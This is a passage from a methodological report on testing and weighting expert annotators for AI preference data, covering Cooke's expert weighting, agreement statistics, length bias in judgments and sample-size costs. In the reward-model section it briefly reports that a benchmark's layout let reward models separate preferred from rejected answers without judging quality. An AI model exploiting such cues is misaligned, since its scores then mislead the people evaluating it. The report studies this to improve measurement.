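| Boris | 200, 300, 450 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.099 |
| Clara | 250, 300, 350 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.77 | 0.003 |

The three figures divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were honest would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck. With N questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analysts calculate

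2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

and look up the probability of a value at least that large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For Anna the sum comes to 2.1, which gives 0.55. Six of the ten true values fall outside Clara's range, although she implied that only one in ten would, so her score is close to zero.

Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. It is Σ p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the scale, here 0 to 1,000, that each band covers. Clara is the most informative and the least accurate. Multiplying each expert's accuracy score by their informativeness score gives Anna 61% of the weight, Boris 38% and Clara 1%. The method also involves finding the best accuracy cutoff and giving no weight to anyone below it. If that removes Clara, Anna gets 62% and Boris 38%.

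Suppose the analysts want the chance that more than 450 samples are positive at an eleventh laboratory, which has no results yet. If each expert's probability is spread evenly within each band, Anna's figures imply about 33%, Boris's 5% and Clara's 4%. The weighted average is 22% and the simple average is 14%. More than 450 samples were positive at two of the first ten laboratories.

A developer could use test scores in a similar way when several experts label the same pair. If their mistakes are unrelated, one expert who is right 90% of the time should outvote five who are right 60% of the time. Agreement among the five multiplies the odds that their label is correct by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, while the one expert's label multiplies the odds by 9.

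### How well the weights carry over to new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with panels of four to 21 experts. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study when they tested both on the same calibration questions used to set the performance weights. This isn't a fair test, because experts who were lucky on those questions get credit for their luck.

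They therefore set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions in each study and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights now did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

The weighted combinations lost part of their advantage on the new questions, where their accuracy score was only about 75% of that of the equally weighted ones. They still scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, which roughly means that their ranges were half as wide. Which combination is better depends on the use, and someone designing a flood barrier might prefer the wider, more accurate range.

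Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. On average, their combined score was 1.6 times that of equal weights. Weighting evidently helps most when a panel includes a very good expert. The ratio was about 2.1 in studies whose best expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others.

Using the ranges experts gave to show their uncertainty improved single best guesses more than weighting the experts by performance did. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of the full ranges. These ratios imply that equal weighting was only about 13% worse than performance weighting.

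Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the method worked on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

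Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with coin tosses. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both get the same weight, and their combined prediction is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined prediction gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then scores that prediction on the removed tail. Over ten tosses, this makes the method look about 100 times worse than it is.

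The bias is real, and splits that hold back several questions reduce it. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software. But Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews described here, so a sceptic could reasonably want an independent group to repeat the analysis.

Even the better test is less reliable with few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, only eight experts received any weight in any split, and seven of those went from no weight to all of it depending on which three questions the analysts held back. Cooke and colleagues accept that such a test supports the general method but not a particular set of weights. A developer should be just as wary of ranking its experts on 16 test items.

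### Whether the best experts were only lucky

Other researchers, including Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler, have questioned whether an expert's score reflects a lasting ability. An expert may score badly because she is distracted, or well because the questions happen to suit her. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For a panel of 15, they created 15 artificial experts by randomly dealing out the real experts' answers to each question, using every answer once. If differences between the real experts were only noise, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones.

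In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of 1,000 shuffled versions of the same panel. Chance would produce two or three such panels. The researchers estimate that noise alone could explain the results in about a fifth of the studies.

This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of questions. It is weaker evidence of a lasting ability, because the experts answered the calibration questions in one elicitation. Someone who slept badly would do worse on all of them, and shuffling would break up that pattern just as it breaks up the pattern produced by real skill. To separate lasting ability from a temporary effect, researchers would have to test the same people again on another day.

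The method has also done less well when conditions were poor. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a World Health Organization project in which 72 experts around the world estimated how people catch food-borne diseases. The experts worked remotely, without the usual face-to-face interviews, and neither they nor the people running the sessions had used the method before. Only four of the 72 (6%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 panels, compared with 97% elsewhere, even though the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. The panels shared many members, so their results aren't independent.

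The experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.40. A developer that gave more weight to its most confident annotators could therefore be favoring the less accurate ones.

Of these cases, Cooke's is most like a developer's in that experts are tested on questions with known answers and then trusted on questions without them. But Cooke's experts estimate quantities, such as the share of infections that come from poultry, which have true values even if nobody knows them. There may be no true answer to which of two correct proofs explains more to a student. Estimating a range also takes a different skill from reading an argument and finding its gap.

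The validation also does not cover the target questions, because their true values rarely become known. Colson and Cooke split the calibration questions and showed that scores on some of them predict scores on others. A developer could likewise check whether applicants who do well on the odd-numbered items of its screening test also do well on the even-numbered ones. A good result would show that the test measures something consistently, but the developer would still have to compare the scores with the experts' real labels.

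## Measuring whether the test predicts label quality in your own project

A developer with several dozen experts can compare their test scores with the quality of their real labels, as long as it also hires some people who failed the test.

### Hiring some people who failed

A workable design has four steps:

1. Every applicant takes the same screening test, and the developer keeps all the scores, including those of people it turns away.
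2. The developer hires everyone who passes and a random third of those who fail, at the same pay.
3. All of them label the same 40 open-ended comparisons, with the order of the pairs and of the two answers shuffled. Nobody who assesses the labels knows the test scores.
4. The developer rates each person's labels by a quality measure it chose in advance and correlates the ratings with the test scores. Each person who failed counts three times, because she stands for three applicants.

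If the developer hires only people who passed the test, it sees only a narrow range of scores, so hiring some who failed is useful even though it looks wasteful. One psychology department admitted doctoral students without regard to their GRE scores, so the 138 who enrolled had almost the same spread of scores as the 204 who applied. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* reports that the scores correlated with academic performance at 0.55 to 0.70, considerably higher than other studies usually find.

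The developer has to choose the quality measure in advance because, if they try several, one will probably look good by luck. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a language model could tell from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had done better with real visitors. In the first data, when the model's repeated votes were unanimous, its verdicts matched the results with a kappa of 0.35. Dooskin then committed to the rule of counting only unanimous verdicts and tried it on new pages, where kappa was −0.10. The second trial had only 33 such verdicts, so it doesn't refute the first, but it shows that a promising early result may not repeat on new data.

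### A panel's verdict

For most projects, the best main measure of an expert's label quality is how often her choices match a panel's verdict. Three specialists from outside the study each read every pair and write down a choice and a reason, then discuss the pairs on which they disagree.

The average of several judges' scores is more reliable than one judge's score. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57. The average of three such scores has a reliability of about 3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80. The experts agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to correctness. The AI model GPT-6 Astra's scores matched the experts' about as well as the experts' scores matched one another on every quality except soundness, so the model would be a poor substitute for a mathematician on the panel.

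A panel can also agree and be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to predict which of two research ideas had worked better, according to published papers. Five people judged each of 45 pairs. Individual predictions matched the panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of the pairs. The agreement was also weaker than it sounds, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

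Dooskin found higher agreement but no better accuracy. Fifteen experts judging web pages agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, but their judgments matched the real results no better than chance. Because their opinions overlapped so much, the 15 were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent experts (15 / (1 + 14 × 0.53)). Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells an automated judge and so benefits if human experts look weak.

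Both tasks required people to predict the result of an experiment. A panel looking for a gap in a proof should do better, because the proof contains all the information it needs. Deciding which explanation will help a student is also a prediction, so a panel could be wrong about it in the same way.

### Agreement after removing the disagreements

Measuring how often annotators agree is cheaper than convening a panel, but the result depends on which labels the developer removes first. Wang and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where the weighting makes large disagreements count for more. They calculated it after removing outlying labels and dropping any pair whose three closest labels still spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3.

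The same two cleaning steps raised kappa from 0.49 for the raw labels to 0.84 in an earlier dataset from the same project, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Also dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.88.

Cleaning can even create agreement where none exists. If three people ignored the answers and chose at random among −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, their labels would fall within two points of one another on about 28% of pairs. Weighted kappa on those pairs alone would be 0.83. The raw kappa of 0.49, unlike the figure after cleaning, shows that the real labels were much better than random.

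The kappa of 0.89 doesn't show that recruiting specialists helped either. Kappa was nearly the same for science and mathematics (0.894) and code (0.897), where annotators needed relevant qualifications or experience, as for general questions (0.896), where the entry requirements were lower. General questions may be easier, though, so the comparison doesn't show that specialists were unnecessary.

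A developer may also improve agreement by removing annotators. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79, partly through clearer instructions, but it also excluded about half of all annotations, including those from annotators who consistently disagreed with others. When the annotators are specialists, the one who consistently disagrees may be the only one who noticed an error.

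Annotators can disagree about a pair of answers even when the pair isn't hopelessly ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs at two different times, once by comparing the two answers and once by rating each answer separately. Dropping the most disputed pairs raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 for the comparisons, but the students mostly disagreed about different pairs when they rated answers separately. A validation study should therefore use every raw label, because dropping disputed pairs removes the bad labels that the screening test is supposed to predict.

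### Answers made worse on purpose

A developer can avoid relying on a panel by making one answer in each pair worse and checking whether experts notice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. They told a model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers, varying qualities such as precision, depth of analysis and willingness to take a position. Across 1,530 comparisons, 51 practising lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time.

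The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have easily beaten the average lawyer. A developer who used these comparisons to measure quality could end up selecting people who like long answers.

Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the worse answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 comparisons with the new versions. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now chose the supposedly worse answer more often.

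If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, the two results separate the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. With length balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time. About 66% of their original preference above chance was associated with length, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 43% to 94%. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the worse answers.

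To avoid this problem, a developer can make the worse answer longer in half of the pairs and damage only one quality at a time. For example, the developer could take a good explanation for a first-year student and replace the worked example with a paragraph of history of about the same length, leaving the proof unchanged. The damage should be moderate. Yang and colleagues could have used versions that a model judge told apart up to 90% of the time, but chose harder ones so that the lawyers wouldn't nearly all succeed. Even balanced pairs test only whether experts notice the kinds of damage the developer thought of.

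### Later results, repeated pairs and reward models

Some expert judgments can be checked later. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), experts ranked 30 projects by how much money they expected each to raise. They worked from printed summaries, on camera and without AI tools, so they couldn't look anything up. In a labelling project, Hanna could predict which of two explanations would teach students more. The developer could then give each explanation to 100 students and set everyone the same exercise.

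Later results can also be a misleading measure of quality. If 70% of students solve the exercise after the better explanation and 60% after the worse one, the worse one will still do better about 7% of the time. Of the 336 recorded winners in Dooskin's main collection of web-page tests, 44% came from tests with no statistically significant difference. The new version also won about three-quarters of the time, so a person could score well by always choosing it. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because of the facts or the judge.

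Repeated pairs are the cheapest measure. The developer shows an expert a pair that the expert judged some days earlier, with the two answers swapped, and checks whether the expert picks the same answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design and included pairs of identical responses, which a careful reader should recognise. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave the same rating to repeated questions 82% of the time, though only five questions were repeated.

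Consistency was lower for personal preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer as before in 68% of them. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

An expert's consistency c limits how accurate she can be. If there are two choices and she doesn't remember her first answer, she can be right at most (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2 of the time, which is 80% for a consistency of 68%. High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Dooskin's model repeated its verdict in all 31 unanimous cases that appeared in two separate runs, even though it did no better than chance against the real results. Inconsistency may also come from the pair of answers being compared. *RLHF May Not Reflect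 Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale in one dataset, and suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers.

The developer could also train a reward model on the labels and measure its accuracy. This measure is the closest to the labels' purpose, but each expert's 40 comparisons are far too few to train a model. The developer would have to train one model on the high scorers' pooled labels and another on the low scorers', with the same number of labels on the same pairs. That would give two results instead of one for each of the 60 experts.

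A reward model can also score well for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, put the preferred mathematics answers in a box and the rejected ones after a heading, so a model could learn to tell them apart by layout. It is also uncertain how much the finished model gains from better labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reproduces a graph in which performance depends on the share of wrong labels, but Liu and colleagues call the link between annotation quality and later performance unclear.

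### How noise and selection hide a real link

As with the essay raters, luck in the measurements will make the correlation in the study lower than the true one. Statisticians call this attenuation. Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the quality measure)

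With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.35 = 0.355, or about 0.36.

Hiring only high scorers lowers it again, an effect called range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of test scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

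If selection halves the spread of scores, u is 0.5 and the correlation falls from 0.355 to about 0.19. Hiring the top 27% of applicants halves the spread when scores follow a bell curve.

The number of experts needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real link. If each expert labels 40 pairs at 15 minutes a pair and $100 an hour, she costs $1,000:

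| Study | Correlation to expect | Experts needed | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurements, full range of applicants | 0.60 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Realistic measurements, full range | 0.36 | 60 | $60,000 |
| Realistic measurements, high scorers only | 0.19 | 220 | $220,000 |

Including people who failed therefore makes the study much cheaper, though it needs somewhat more than 60 experts because some people are counted three times. If experts are scarce, the developer can have each one label more pairs. Doubling the pairs to 80 each would raise the quality measure's reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and cut the number of experts needed to about 45, but the labelling would cost $90,000.

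The developer can estimate the quality measure's reliability by rating each expert separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered pairs. If the two ratings correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.33 gives 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation between test scores and label quality, 0.355, by √0.5 then gives 0.50, which is the correlation expected if luck didn't affect the quality measure. The developer shouldn't also correct for luck in the test, because it will keep choosing people by the same imperfect scores.

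The analysis should also use the full scores rather than pass or fail. Splitting people at the median score would reduce the correlation from 0.355 to 0.28 and raise the number of experts needed from 60 to about 95. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) lists this kind of splitting and having too few participants among the common problems in pilot selection research.

A small study that finds no clear correlation between test scores and label quality doesn't show that the test is useless. With 30 experts and an observed correlation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.44, which includes the 0.36 expected from a good test.

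### What the test adds to other evidence

A test can predict label quality and still be unnecessary if the developer could have learned the same thing from a CV. Carretta and Ree report that tests of flying knowledge and of psychomotor ability, such as hand-eye coordination, improve predictions of pilots' performance even when selectors already have a measure of general cognitive ability. A developer can ask the same question about its test with a regression, which finds the combination of two scores that best predicts quality. The share of the variation in quality that the two explain together is

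R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a is the test's correlation with quality, b is the other evidence's correlation with quality, and c is the correlation between the two. The table uses 0.36 for a and invented figures for the rest:

| Other evidence | b | c | Explained without the test | Explained with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 0.25 | 0.40 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.0 points |
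| Agreement with the panel on a few trial pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.0% | 17.0% | 8.0 points |
| Review of written reasons | 0.45 | 0.50 | 20.3% | 22.7% | 2.4 points |

In this example, the test usefully adds to credentials but adds little once a specialist has read an applicant's reasons. It may still be worth keeping as a first stage, because a computer can mark hundreds of tests for the price of a few reviews. A study would need about 85 experts to detect the test's gain over credentials and about 250 to detect its gain over the review.

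The developer should keep the other evidence separate from the quality measure by having one panel judge the trial pairs and another set the final verdicts. If the same three people do both, agreement with them will predict quality partly because an applicant who shares their tastes does well on both. The developer should also work out how to combine the test score with the other evidence using data from some of the experts, then check the result on the others, for the same reason that Cooke's weights needed testing on fresh questions.

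### Correctness and other qualities

The test may predict label quality differently when one answer contains a significant error than when both are sound and the choice depends on something else, such as clarity. A single overall correlation can hide this difference, so the panel should sort the comparisons into these two groups before seeing any labels. The developer then calculates a correlation for each group.

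The test should predict the first group better because finding an error there takes the same knowledge and care as answering the test items. When both answers are sound, Hanna's choice depends on what she thinks the student already knows and how much detail she finds helpful, which the test items don't measure. If bonuses for audit results distract her from clarity, her labels in the second group will also suffer.

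Suppose 60 experts produce these results, with a test reliability of 0.7:

| Comparisons | Observed correlation | 95% interval | Reliability of the quality measure | Correlation corrected for luck in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer has an error | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Both answers are sound | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The first correlation is three times the second before correction, but only about twice as large after it. Part of the observed gap comes from the panel's less reliable verdicts about clarity. With only 60 people, the intervals overlap, so the developer would need more experts to be sure the correlations differ.

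How much the second group matters depends on the answers the experts read. In *HelpSteer2*, ratings of correctness correlated with overall helpfulness at 0.94, and ratings of verbosity at 0.06. This suggests someone who judges correctness well will get most overall preferences right. But the annotators weren't specialists, the prompts excluded programming, and people who like an answer may rate it highly on everything.

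The link can also weaken as models improve. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 0.50 in the second, probably because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. If models become correct nearly all the time in some subject, comparisons there will stop depending on correctness, and a test of error-finding will predict less about the labels.

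### Fields with no checkable tasks or too few experts

In some subjects, such as literary translation, a machine can mark almost nothing. The developer can then use deliberately damaged answers, balanced for length, as test items, but it needs to measure label quality another way in the study. Otherwise, the study would only show that people who notice one kind of damage notice it again.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, offer a way to estimate attention with no answer key at all. One answer in each pair comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful readers prefer the stronger model's answer with probability m, and an annotator reads carefully a share e of the time and otherwise guesses, she will choose it with probability

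½ + e × (m − ½)

If m is 0.7 and she chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, e is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. But after 100 pairs the margin of error on e is about ±0.5, so the method needs many hundreds of pairs per person. The developer also has to know m, because a careful person comparing two similar models can give the same results as a careless person comparing two very different ones. Cai and Li designed the method for ordinary chatbot users, and an expert with good reasons to prefer the weaker model's plainer translations would look careless under it.

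A developer can also take less on trust by asking experts about questions they know well. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people from 32 fields who had formal education and at least three years' work experience. The experts wrote questions from their own professional lives and then judged AI-written answers. The researchers checked 60 questions in each of the two fields they knew, medicine and engineering, and agreed with more than 85% of the labels for most of the qualities judged. They did not check the other 30 fields this way, so a developer copying this design should pay outside specialists to check a sample of labels in each field its own staff don't know.

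If a field has only six experts, the correlation between their test scores and label quality would have to be about 0.81 or higher to be statistically significant, so studying that field alone is pointless. The developer can instead combine fields by comparing each expert with the average for her own field. Twelve fields of six experts each would give 72 people, about enough to detect a correlation of 0.36. Combining fields assumes that the tests work about equally well in all of them. If they don't, a good test in number theory could mask a useless one in law.

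In the meantime, the developer should use a small field's test only to catch people who lack basic knowledge, not to rank the rest. The developer can have two experts label each important pair independently and ask a third to decide when they disagree. It can also ask all six experts to explain their choices on the same ten pairs. That produces 60 short explanations, which a specialist can read in a day.
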